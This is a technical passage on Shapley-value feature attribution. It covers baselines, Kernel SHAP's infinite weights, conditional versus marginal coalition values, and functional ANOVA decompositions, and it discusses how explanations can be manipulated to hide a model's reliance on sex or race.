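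Their own formula for linear models does not always meet this requirement. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b with independent features, they give each feature the credit wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) and set φ₀ = b. These terms add up to f(x) only if the sum of all wⱼE[xⱼ] is zero, as it is when every feature has mean 0. For example, suppose f(x) = 2x + 5, x has mean 3, and we explain x = 4. The prediction is 13 and the credit is 2, but 5 + 2 is only 7. The credits are right, but the constant should be b plus the sum of all wⱼE[xⱼ], as Aas and colleagues give it. This is the average prediction, which is 11 here.

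The R package shapr prints φ₀ in a column headed "none". In an example by Jullum and colleagues, where a model predicts daily bicycle rentals, this column shows 4,537 for every day. The seven credits for the first day bring the total down to about 863. The user must supply φ₀, and Jullum and colleagues recommend the mean of the observed outcomes used to fit the model, provided the model is approximately unbiased. For a linear regression with an intercept, fitted by ordinary least squares, this mean equals the mean prediction on the training data. For other models, the two can differ, and the credits then include the difference.

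### Errors at the two ends

Every feature comes first in 1/n of the orders and last in 1/n, so v(∅) has weight −1/n in each feature's credit and v(N) has weight 1/n. An error in either value spreads equally over all the features, including any that are irrelevant to the prediction. Errors in the values of other coalitions move credit between features without changing the total.

A wrong v(∅) often comes from averaging over a different distribution from the one used for the other values. Suppose a program draws each feature separately in the four-row example. Each feature is 1 half the time, so all four inputs become equally likely and the average output is 30 instead of 33. Using 30 with the correct values of 52, 54 and 60 for the other subsets raises the credits to 14 and 16.

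*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives a simpler example. The model multiplies two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The average output is 0.5, but drawing the features independently gives an average of 0.25. For the input (1,1), the prediction is 1, so the credits must add up to 0.5 with the first average and 0.75 with the second. Each total is correct for its own distribution, as long as all the coalition values use that distribution.

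The same effect explains some of the disagreement between published methods. Merrick and Taly consider a model that recommends hiring only men who are good lifters, and explain its score of 1 for such an applicant. The model recommends half of all applicants, so averaging over actual applicants gives a baseline of 0.50, and the credits add up to 0.50. Drawing the two features separately gives a baseline of 0.45 and a total of 0.55. Treating all four combinations as equally likely gives a baseline of 0.25 and a total of 0.75. Because the totals differ, the credits would disagree even if every method divided its total by the same rule.

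An estimator may also miss f(x), the correct value for the full coalition. A method that averages over training rows close to x returns the mean output of those rows, even when every feature is known. A regression trained to imitate the model also only approximates f(x). If such an estimate gave 57 for the full coalition in the four-row example, the credits would fall to 11 and 13. Running the model on x and using its output makes the total correct, but does not correct errors in coalitions that contain only some of the features.

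### The choice of population

The average prediction depends on the population chosen, and no single population is correct. Aas and colleagues use the example of predicting the probability that a particular person will crash their car. If the reference distribution covers everyone with a driving licence, the Shapley values explain why this person's risk differs from the average driver's. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, compares the person only with similar people. A young driver's risk might be well above the average for all drivers but below the average for young drivers.

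In the four-row example, suppose we compare the input (1,1) only with inputs that also have x₁ = 1:

| Known features | All inputs | Inputs with x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 52 |
| first only | 52 | 52 |
| second only | 54 | 60 |
| both | 60 | 60 |

The credits change from 12.5 and 14.5 to 0 and 8. Feature 1 gets no credit because everyone in the new population has the same value for it. Merrick and Taly treat explanations as contrastive for this reason. An attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gives for the reference inputs, so the question it answers depends partly on the population chosen.

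In lending, this choice can change the reason an applicant is given for being declined. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate a declined applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of their available revolving credit. When they compare this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to the difference in score. They then compare the applicant with people who passed despite more similar payment histories and who use 27% of their revolving credit on average. Revolving credit now contributes most, even though the applicant's record and the model are unchanged. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describe comparing an applicant with those at or just above the passing score, or with all applicants.

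Sudjianto and Burakov compute these score contributions by substituting values from the passing applicants' records, which works with any comparison group. Conditional values are undefined when the known values never occur in the comparison group, such as a recent serious delinquency if nobody who passed had one. Someone who wants conditional values therefore can't always use the most interesting comparison group.

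Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common references, including an input of all zeros, the mean of each feature and a blurred version of an image. They argue that a study should always report which reference it used. The four-row example supports this, because a reader learns little from its total credit of 27 without knowing the baseline of 33 and the inputs it averages over.

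### Infinite weights in the least-squares form

Kernel SHAP does not apply the Shapley formula directly. It fits a linear function to the coalition values, choosing φ₀ to φₙ to minimise

Σ k(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]², with k(S) = (n − 1) / [B × |S| × (n − |S|)]

The outer sum runs over all coalitions, the inner sum over the features in S, and B is the number of coalitions with |S| members. With these weights, the best-fitting φ₁ to φₙ are exactly the Shapley values. However, |S| is zero for the empty coalition and n − |S| is zero for the full one, so both weights are infinite.

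*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) treats the infinite weights as constraints. Any error at an infinitely weighted point would make the weighted sum of errors infinite, so the fit must satisfy φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) exactly. The remaining coalitions determine how to divide the total. *FastSHAP* (2021) first subtracts v(∅), which leaves the sum rule as the only constraint.

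In the four-row example, the constraints are φ₀ = 33 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 27. The two coalitions with one member have equal weights, so the remaining task is to minimise

(19 − φ₁)² + (21 − φ₂)²

Without the sum rule, the best fit would be 19 and 21, which add up to 40, 13 more than the rule allows. Covert and Lee's general solution subtracts a correction from the unconstrained fit, here 6.5 from each feature, which gives 12.5 and 14.5.

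Aas and colleagues mention a second treatment, which replaces the infinite weights with a large number such as 1,000,000. The fit then misses the ends slightly, by about three millionths at each end in the four-row example. With a weight of only 1, the fitted line would start at 35.17 and finish at 62.17, although the credits in this example would still be correct. Constraints avoid the need to choose a weight, and Lundberg and Lee point out that they can also eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting.

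When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, these programs sample some of them but always include the empty and full coalitions. The credits then add up to the correct total however few other coalitions the program evaluates, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are accurate. In the four-row example, credits of 20 and 7 would also add up to the correct total.

### Probabilities and log-odds

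The average prediction also depends on the scale of the output. In the earlier example of two equally likely inputs with predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, averaging the probabilities gives a baseline of 0.70, while averaging the log-odds gives a baseline that converts to a probability of 0.75. For the second input, the difference divided among the features is 0.20 in probability or 1.10 in log-odds. Converting the log-odds baseline to a probability and reporting it as the average risk would overstate that risk by five percentage points.

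The difference grows as predictions spread out. Sudjianto and Burakov take log-odds of 0 and 4, which average 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, and the log-odds of that average are only 1.05. Both 2 and 1.05 are in log-odds, so stating the units can still leave the baseline unclear.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study what happens to the credits. Their models add two independent, normally distributed features and a constant to get a score, then convert it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. They also consider a third output, the accept-or-reject decision, which is 1 if the score is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

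Their probit model uses the cumulative normal curve, with a constant of 1 and two features that have mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The average score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84, but the average probability is 0.66. The model accepts 67% of inputs. An input with both features at their means has the average score, so both features get a credit of 0 when we explain the score. Its probability is 0.84, which is above average, so when we explain the probability, the formulas give the features credits of 0.135 and 0.048.

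Learning that a feature is at its mean doesn't change the expected score, but it rules out extreme scores. The curve that converts scores to probabilities flattens above one half, so a very low score reduces the probability by more than an equally unusual high score raises it. Ruling out both therefore raises the expected probability, so a feature can receive credit even when its value is average.

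Kumar and Chandran find that the choice of output can also change the sign of a feature's credit and which feature is most important. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that rescaling credits from log-odds to probabilities changed the order of important features. A bank might use a model's probabilities to forecast its default rate and the model's decisions to reject applicants. An explanation computed for the probabilities could then give the wrong main reason for a rejection.

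## How much of a prediction does partial information recover?

An explanation has to account for the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, f(x) − E[f(X)]. The normalised value of a coalition is the part of this gap that we expect once we know the features in S. Dividing it by the whole gap gives a recovery share:

r(S) = (E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]) / (f(x) − E[f(X)])

The share is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full one. For the input (1,1) in the four-row example, the gap is 60 − 33 = 27. Feature 1 alone recovers 19 of it, or 70%, and feature 2 alone recovers 21, or 78%. These shares add up to 148%.

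They exceed 100% because the features carry overlapping information. Each value makes the other more likely, so learning x₂ = 1 after x₁ = 1 adds only 8.

### Recovery for a single input

The other inputs show how differently the same model can behave:

| Explained input | Gap | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −23 | −19 (83%) | −21 (91%) |
| (1,0) | −13 | +19 (−146%) | −21 (162%) |
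| (0,1) | −3 | −19 (633%) | +21 (−700%) |
| (1,1) | 27 | 19 (70%) | 21 (78%) |

For (1,0), the prediction is 20. Learning x₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 33 to 52, away from the prediction. Learning x₂ = 0 instead lowers it from 33 to 12, past the prediction. Adding feature 1 then raises the value to 20, so the share recovered falls from 162% to 100% as the coalition grows.

The conditional value of 52 is still the best guess over all inputs with x₁ = 1, but for (1,0) it raises the squared error from 169 to 1,024.

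The percentages for (0,1) are so large because its gap is only −3. The share is undefined if a prediction equals the average. Amounts in the units of the prediction are therefore safer to report than percentages.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) looks for small sets of features that, when fixed at the explained input's values, make a classifier's decision probable enough. This probability is a conditional value for a model that outputs 1 when the decision is the same as for x and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature can lower this value too, so standard algorithms for finding a minimal set can fail, as *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) points out.

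Suppose a model accepts an applicant when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and that 60% of applicants are (0,1), 10% are (1,0), and 15% each are (0,0) and (1,1). To explain why it accepted a (1,0) applicant, we look for a set of features whose values make acceptance more than 50% likely. An algorithm that starts with both features and tries to drop one at a time will keep both, because either feature alone gives a probability of only 40%. It never tests the empty set, which meets the threshold because the model accepts 70% of all applicants.

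### Recovery on average

When we average over the reference distribution, extra features never hurt. To prove this, write m_S for E[f(X) | X_S], the conditional value of S as it varies with the random input, and let T be a coalition that contains S. Then

m_T − E[f(X)] = (m_S − E[f(X)]) + (m_T − m_S)

Square both sides and take the average. Among inputs with the same X_S, the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero by the tower property, so the cross term disappears:

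Var(m_T) = Var(m_S) + E[(m_T − m_S)²]

The last term is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Var(m_S) is the explained variance of S, which measures how far the conditional values spread around the average prediction. It therefore never falls as the coalition grows. If T is the full coalition, m_T is f(X), and the equation becomes the law of total variance:

Var(f(X)) = Var(m_S) + E[(f(X) − m_S)²]

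The left side does not depend on S, so any rise in explained variance lowers the expected squared error, the last term, by the same amount.

In the four-row example, the total variance is 521. The normalised value of feature 1 is 19 or −19 for every input, so it explains 19² = 361 of that variance. In the same way, feature 2 explains 21² = 441.

| Known features | Explained variance | Expected squared error |
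|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 521 |
| first only | 361 | 160 |
| second only | 441 | 80 |
| both | 521 | 0 |

Learning x₁ makes the guess worse for (0,1) and much worse for (1,0), but these inputs make up only 20% of the population. In the other 80%, the squared error drops from 529 to 16 for (0,0) and from 729 to 64 for (1,1).

Explained variance is also a weighted average of the recovery shares, where each input's weight is proportional to its probability times its squared gap. Feature 1 explains 361/521, or 69%, of the variance, which is the weighted average of its four shares. The input (0,1) has a share of 633% but a weight of less than 0.2%. Explained variance equals this weighted average for any model, because the error f(X) − m_S is uncorrelated with m_S.

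*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) uses explained variance as the coalition function. Adding a feature never lowers explained variance, so no feature can have a negative Shapley value. Feature 1 adds 361 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 220.5. Feature 2's Shapley value is 300.5. Unlike the average of signed credits, these values rank the features over the whole population.

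### Redundancy and exclusive-or

If two features determine each other, as a feature and its exact copy do, either one recovers as much of the prediction as the other, because knowing one means knowing both. Owen and Prieur give the example f = 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 1,000,000 times x₂. The first term is a trillion times as large as the second, but either feature alone recovers the whole prediction. A copy does this even if the model never uses it, though whether it then deserves credit is a separate question.

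Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme when the two features are independent and each equals 1 half the time. Knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected output, so either one alone explains none of the variance, while the two together explain all of it. Similarly, if a function of ten such features outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, any nine of them explain none of the variance.

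A feature can also recover nothing on its own in a model without interactions. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, imagine an exam in which doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but few do both, and only 25% in total do both or neither. Of those who attend, a quarter did the homework, so their expected score is 4 × 1/4 + 2 = 3. Of those who don't attend, three quarters did the homework, so their expected score is also 4 × 3/4 = 3. Attendance alone therefore recovers nothing, although it raises the expected score by 2 points once we know whether a student did the homework.

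We can detect such effects by subtracting the separate explained variances from the joint one. The result is 3 − 2.25 − 0 = 0.75 for the exam, 1/4 for exclusive-or, and 521 − 361 − 441 = −281 for the four-row example. A negative result means that the overlap between the features outweighs any gain from knowing them together.

The result can also be zero when the features interact and are correlated. König and colleagues compare two models of normally distributed features with variance 1. The first is x₁ + x₂ with independent features. The second adds √6 × x₁x₂ and gives the features a correlation of 0.5. In both models, each feature alone explains half the variance. In the second model, the gain from the interaction cancels the loss from the overlap, so each of the four coalitions explains the same fraction of the total variance as in the first.

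To separate the two effects, König and colleagues find the additive model that comes closest to f in mean squared error. Whatever this model misses is the pure interaction, which averages to zero once we know either feature. In the four-row example, the best additive model starts from 33, adds or subtracts 10 for feature 1, and adds or subtracts 15 for feature 2:

| Input | Model output | Best additive model | Pure interaction |
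|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| (1,0) | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| (0,1) | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| (1,1) | 60 | 58 | +2 |

The additive part has a variance of 505 and the interaction 16. Neither feature alone can recover any of the interaction, so the 361 and 441 they recover separately come entirely from the additive part. Their sum exceeds 505 by 297, which is the overlap. The difference of −281 is the gain of 16 from the interaction minus the overlap of 297.

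In the same table, feature 1 alone recovers 19 for the input (1,1), of which 10 comes from its own effect and 9 from making x₂ = 1 more likely. Feature 2 alone recovers 21, of which 15 comes from its own effect and 6 from making x₁ = 1 more likely.

On real data, this split can correct a misleading ranking. König and colleagues predict wine quality from ten chemical properties and measure how much explained variance is lost when each property is removed. Citric acidity looks irrelevant by this measure because other properties carry the same information, yet it is one of the best single predictors. Residual sugar looks important but predicts quality poorly on its own. Sugar raises a wine's density, and the two have opposite effects on predicted quality, so each masks the other's effect unless both are known.

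### Additive decompositions with correlated features

Conditional values also split a prediction into a term for each coalition. In the four-row example, the prediction for (1,1) is

60 = 33 + 19 + 21 − 13

The terms are the average prediction, the normalised value of each feature, and a correction for the pair. With more features, the term for a coalition S is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T) over all subsets T of S. Dividing each coalition's term equally among its members gives the Shapley values, as it did for (1 OR 1). In this example they are 19 − 6.5 = 12.5 and 21 − 6.5 = 14.5.

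If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition, now usually called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), in 1948. If the features are correlated, the variances no longer add up, and the pair term can be nonzero even if the model has no interaction. For the linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and standard normal features with correlation ρ, Owen and Prieur obtain a pair term of −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂.

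*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) keeps this decomposition and calls an interaction synergy if the covariance between its term and the model's output is positive, and redundancy if it is negative. In the four-row example, the pair term is 17 for (0,0), −11 for (1,0), −5 for (0,1) and −13 for (1,1). Its covariance with the output is −281, as before, so the pair counts as redundant. The label describes only the net effect, so it does not show the small pure interaction in this example.

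Based on this theory, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data and checking whether it predicts as well as the model being explained. If it does, they say, one can generally trust SHAP explanations for that dataset. On hourly bicycle rental data, a neural network had a squared error of 6.59% of the total variance, and a purely additive model had 17.4%. Adding low-order interactions to the additive model reduced its error to 6.23%. The interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day is important, and a single score per feature cannot show it separately.

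The check is better at finding interactions than at finding redundancy. In another of König and colleagues' exam examples, homework and ten hours of study are worth 4 points each, and 75% of students do both or neither. An additive model fits this rule perfectly. But for a student who did both, the gap is 4 points and each feature alone recovers 3, so the pair term is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theorems, under which some additive models have nonzero pair terms when features are correlated.

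A different decomposition, which Charles Stone and Giles Hooker developed for dependent features, removes this artefact. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. For two features, this gives the best additive model and pure interaction in the table above. Until recently, there was no explicit formula for the terms when features were dependent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found one for binary features. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by

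ψ_S(x) = (−1)^(number of 1s in x_S) / (2^|S| × P(X_S = x_S))

Dividing by the probability makes the interaction average to zero. In the four-row example, the matching inputs are four times as common as the others, so their interaction must be a quarter of the size and have the opposite sign. It is +2 for the matching inputs and −8 for the others.

The formula gives a unique decomposition only if every combination of values can occur. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends it to features with any number of categories and any form of dependence, but the decomposition is still unique only if all combinations can occur. If two features are always equal, for example, the data cannot determine which of them an effect belongs to. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues,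 2026) gives an explicit form when each feature has a bounded range and the joint density stays between two positive limits, which excludes Gaussian features.

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) describes TreeHFD, an algorithm for ensembles of decision trees. The algorithm estimates the terms of the Hoeffding decomposition from a sample of data without assuming that the features are independent.

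These terms also define credits, which differ from those based on conditional values. For the input (1,1), dividing the interaction of 2 equally gives 11 to feature 1 and 16 to feature 2, instead of 12.5 and 14.5. The corresponding coalition value of feature 1 alone is 33 + 10 = 43, instead of 52. This value isolates the feature's own additive effect, but it is not the best guess for someone who knows only that x₁ = 1. A guess of 43 has an expected squared error of 337, compared with 256 for a guess of 52.

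### Recovering the output and recovering the truth

Explained variance measures how well partial information recovers the model's output, whether or not the model is accurate. Suppose the real outcome in the four-row example averages 33 whatever the features are, so the model has learned a pattern that does not exist. Knowing both features still recovers 100% of every prediction. But v(S) becomes a worse forecast of the outcome as we add features. Compared with always guessing 33, its mean squared error is 361 higher when we know feature 1 and 521 higher when we know both.

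This difference disappears with a perfect model. If a classifier's output f(x) equals the true probability p(y | x) of a label y, averaging it over the missing features gives v(S) = p(y | x_S), the true probability of the label given only the known features. This follows from the same law of probability that justified using the mean. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, call this case the optimal-model limit. A good but imperfect classifier comes close to this limit because small errors in its output have only a limited effect on the conditional values.

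*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines two kinds of predictive power for a coalition. The first is how much the loss falls when we use the existing model's conditional values instead of its average prediction. The second is how much the loss falls with the best possible model for those features. The two are equal if the existing model is optimal and the loss is squared error for regression or cross-entropy for classification. In the cross-entropy case, both equal the mutual information between the label and the known features, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label. Like explained variance, mutual information never falls as the coalition grows.

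Frye and colleagues tested the limit on the Drug Consumption dataset. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. The forest classified 82.2% of the test cases correctly, while the larger class made up 57% of the data. Because all the features were binary, Frye and colleagues could estimate conditional values directly by sampling people who had the same answers for the known features.

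They then trained a separate forest on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of features. They measured each forest's accuracy as the average probability it gave to the correct label, which is the accuracy it would have if it chose labels at random according to its predicted probabilities. They then applied the Shapley formula to these 1,024 accuracies to get each feature's average contribution to accuracy when models are retrained without the missing features.

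Frye and colleagues explained the original forest's probability for each person's actual label and averaged the credits over people. If v(S) matches the output of a forest trained on S alone, these averages should equal the ten numbers measured directly using 1,024 training runs. They report that the two sets of numbers agreed, so conditional averaging with one fixed model reproduced the direct measurement.

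Retraining is a demanding test because the new forests never use the original model's predictions. But the agreement is between averages over many people, so errors in individual explanations could cancel. It also does not show that v(S) matched the retrained forest for every subset, because each feature's score combines all 1,024 accuracies. The dataset was also favourable, because it had few enough combinations of answers that matching people were easy to find.

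Even exact conditional values left much of each prediction undetermined. The squared difference between the forest's predicted probability and the conditional value averaged 0.0436 over people and over subsets drawn with the Shapley weights, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. No estimator can do better on average, because the known answers do not determine the forest's output.

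## What changes if the missing features are drawn without regard to the known ones?

The marginal value of a coalition S keeps the known features at the explained input's values and draws the missing ones from their overall distribution, as if the known values said nothing about them:

m(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] = Σ f(x_S, z) × P(X_rest = z)

The resulting value differs from the conditional value only in the weights, which are P(X_rest = z) instead of P(X_rest = z | X_S = x_S). The missing features keep their dependence on each other, because each draw takes all of them from the same input.

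To estimate m(S), a program takes a background dataset, usually the training data, overwrites the known features in every row with their values from x, and averages the model's outputs. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) say in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* that this is straightforward and that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows. The main practical attraction of the marginal value is that nobody has to estimate a conditional distribution.

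In the four-row example, 80% of the inputs with x₁ = 1 also have x₂ = 1. The marginal value uses 50%, the share among all inputs, so for the input (1,1)

m({1}) = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40

m({2}) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45

| Known features | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 33 |
| first only | 52 | 40 |
| second only | 54 | 45 |
| both | 60 | 60 |

Feature 1 now adds 7 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 11 instead of 12.5. Feature 2 adds 12 or 20, so its Shapley value is 16 instead of 14.5. The total is 27 either way. (The Hoeffding decomposition also gave 11 and 16, but only because the probabilities in this example are symmetric.)

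The difference comes from the terms containing x₂ in the model's formula, 10 + 10x₁ + 20x₂ + 20x₁x₂. Setting x₁ = 1 raises the average of 10x₁ by 5 and the average of 20x₁x₂ by 2. It leaves the average of 20x₂ at 10, whereas conditioning on x₁ = 1 raises it to 16. When only x₁ = 1 is known, the marginal value of 40 predicts the model's output with an expected squared error of 400, compared with 256 for the conditional value of 52. Frye and colleagues measured the same disadvantage on their drug data, where the mean squared error was 0.0634 for marginal values and 0.0436 for conditional ones.

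Supporters of the marginal value want to answer a different question. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the marginal value shows how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take a certain value, while the conditional value shows what to expect after observing that value. Many papers therefore call the marginal value "interventional".

### Averaging over baselines

A simpler version takes the missing values from a single reference input x′, called a baseline:

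b(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

This needs one run of the model per coalition. The marginal value is the average of b(S) when x′ is a random draw from the reference distribution, and because the Shapley value is linear in the coalition function, the credits average in the same way. For the input (1,1):

| Baseline x′ | Probability | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
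| (1,0) | 0.1 | 0 | 40 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | 30 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| weighted average | | 11 | 16 |

A feature gets no credit if the baseline has the same value for it, so a single baseline can make an important feature look irrelevant.

### When the two values agree

If the known features are independent of the missing ones, then P(X_rest = z | X_S = x_S) = P(X_rest = z) for every z. The two sums then have the same terms, so v(S) = m(S). If all the features are independent of each other, this holds for every coalition, so the Shapley values are also equal.

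The proof only requires the known features to be independent of the missing ones. Miroshnikov and colleagues use this to avoid choosing between the marginal and conditional values. They group dependent features and treat each group as a single player. If the groups are independent of each other, the two values are equal for any collection of whole groups. Grouping makes the explanation coarser. In the four-row example, the two features would form one group with a credit of 27, and we would not learn how to divide it between them.

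### Combinations that do not occur

The main argument for conditioning is that marginal averaging runs the model on inputs that never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, where the known features might include "never married" while the values drawn for the missing ones include "husband". Nothing in training ensures that a model behaves sensibly on such an input. In this dataset, marginal values gave marital status more credit than relationship, while conditional values gave the two equal credit because they are so closely linked.

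Papers often call such inputs "off-manifold", where the manifold is the region where real data lie. A model can match the true function perfectly within this region and still give arbitrary outputs outside it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out that the model's marginal explanations could then differ drastically from those of the true function, even though no test on real data would find an error.

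Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal explanations go wrong in an outlier-detection task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and for 99% of the points all 20 features were noisy readings of it. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, classified every point correctly. An outlier is unusual because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the five largest Shapley values.

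A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two thirds were wrong at the highest (0.15). Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

The errors arise because mixing values from different points creates new outliers. Suppose an outlier has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, and only feature 7, which is near 0, is known. About half of the background points have nearly all their features near 1. Putting the value of feature 7 into one of these points makes that point an outlier, so feature 7 can receive credit for an anomaly it has nothing to do with. In one explanation that Frye and colleagues show, feature 7 got more credit than features 2, 4 and 5.

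Frye and colleagues sampled from the exact distributions, so estimation error does not explain the gap. However, they judged correctness by how they had generated the data. If the forest rates a point with only feature 7 out of line as an outlier, the marginal credits correctly describe the forest's behaviour but wrongly explain why the point is unusual.

Averaging credits over people, as in the drug study, should show how much each feature adds to accuracy, but marginal averages can be misleading. Frye and colleagues constructed an example in which one feature represents disease severity, another represents treatment intensity, and the label represents whether the patient dies. The marginal average for treatment was negative, suggesting that the feature makes the model less accurate, while both conditional averages were positive. The same happened with real data on abalone, a shellfish,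 where the features include four weights and three lengths that are all closely correlated.

### Hiding a model's dependence on sex

If outputs on impossible inputs affect an explanation, someone can change the explanation without changing any real prediction. Suppose the other features determine a person's sex, so that sex = g(other features) for everyone in the dataset. Replacing sex with g(other features) in the model's formula gives a new model that doesn't use sex as an input but has the same output for every real person. The marginal credit for sex drops to zero, while the conditional credit stays the same.

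Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when the entry for sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate on test cases. The average marginal credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits were similar for both networks.

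The zero is correct in the narrow sense that switching the entry for sex alone no longer changes the output. But an auditor might wrongly take it as evidence that the network now treats men and women alike, when nearly all its predictions are the same as before. Taufiq and colleagues describe a more extreme attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, in which a model uses only a sensitive feature such as race on real inputs but behaves differently on artificial ones, so race gets no credit.

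### Stability across similar models

Two models with similar outputs also have similar conditional credits, by the bound of Miroshnikov and colleagues mentioned earlier. For models f and g, it is

E[Σ (φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g))²] ≤ E[(f(X) − g(X))²]

The sum runs over the features.

Marginal credits have no such guarantee. Take the version of the four-row example in which the two features always agree, so that (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.5. The input (1,0) never occurs, so we can change the model's output for it freely:

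| Output for (1,0) | Conditional credits for (1,1) | Marginal credits for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 10 and 15 |
| 120 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 35 and −10 |

The features don't have to be identical for this to happen. In an example by Miroshnikov and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are noisy copies of the same hidden quantity, and x₃ is independent of both. Suppose the hidden quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ then differ by x₁ − x₂, which is typically about 0.14 in size. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the marginal credits of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 1 in the first model but 2 and 0 in the second. Their conditional credits are 1 and 1 in the first model and 1.01 and 0.99 in the second.

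Large coefficients of opposite sign make the problem worse. With the noise reduced to 0.01, the outputs of the model 10(x₁ − x₂) are again typically about 0.14 from zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction equals the average prediction, 0. The marginal credits are 10 and −10, and the conditional ones are 0.001 and −0.001. This example helps explain a common complaint, repeated in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, that marginal values inflate the importance of correlated features. Since marginal and conditional credits have the same total, a feature can gain credit only if others lose it, so the inflation is worst when large credits cancel.

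Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that similar models get similar marginal credits if the models are compared on the artificial inputs that marginal averaging creates as well as on real inputs. If they are compared only on real inputs, a small difference between the models can produce an arbitrarily large difference in credits when some combinations of two features are much rarer than they would be if the features were independent.

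Anyone who regularly retrains a model could see the marginal reasons for a decision change even when the decision does not, because many different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. But x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ are still different formulas, and their predictions would diverge if x₁ and x₂ stopped moving together. Miroshnikov and colleagues say the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. In their later paper on sampling, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues focus on marginal values because financial regulation concerns how a model's structure depends on its inputs.

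### Manipulation through rare inputs

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, reply that conditional values can also be manipulated, through inputs that are rare rather than impossible. They multiply the size of a change to the model at each input by the probability density there. Their standard is that if the largest product is ε, every coalition's value should change by at most a fixed multiple of ε. They prove that neither baseline nor conditional values meet this standard.

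The proof uses the model f = x₁ with two independent standard normal features, and explains an input (0, T) where T is very large. It then adds a constant C to the output when x₂ = T, which changes v({2}) from 0 to C. This example is weaker than it looks because the altered inputs have total probability zero, so the conditional expectation given x₂ = T is not unique. The altered inputs also include the explained input, whose prediction rises by C, so its explanation ought to change.

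The example becomes convincing if the explained input is (0, 4) and the model adds 10 to its output when x₂ is between 3.9 and 4.1, except when x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1. This addition changes the output for fewer than 3 in 100,000 inputs and leaves the explained prediction at 0. But it changes the output for 92% of the inputs with x₂ = 4, so v({2}) rises from 0 to 9.2. The credits change from 0 for both features to −4.6 for feature 1 and 4.6 for feature 2.

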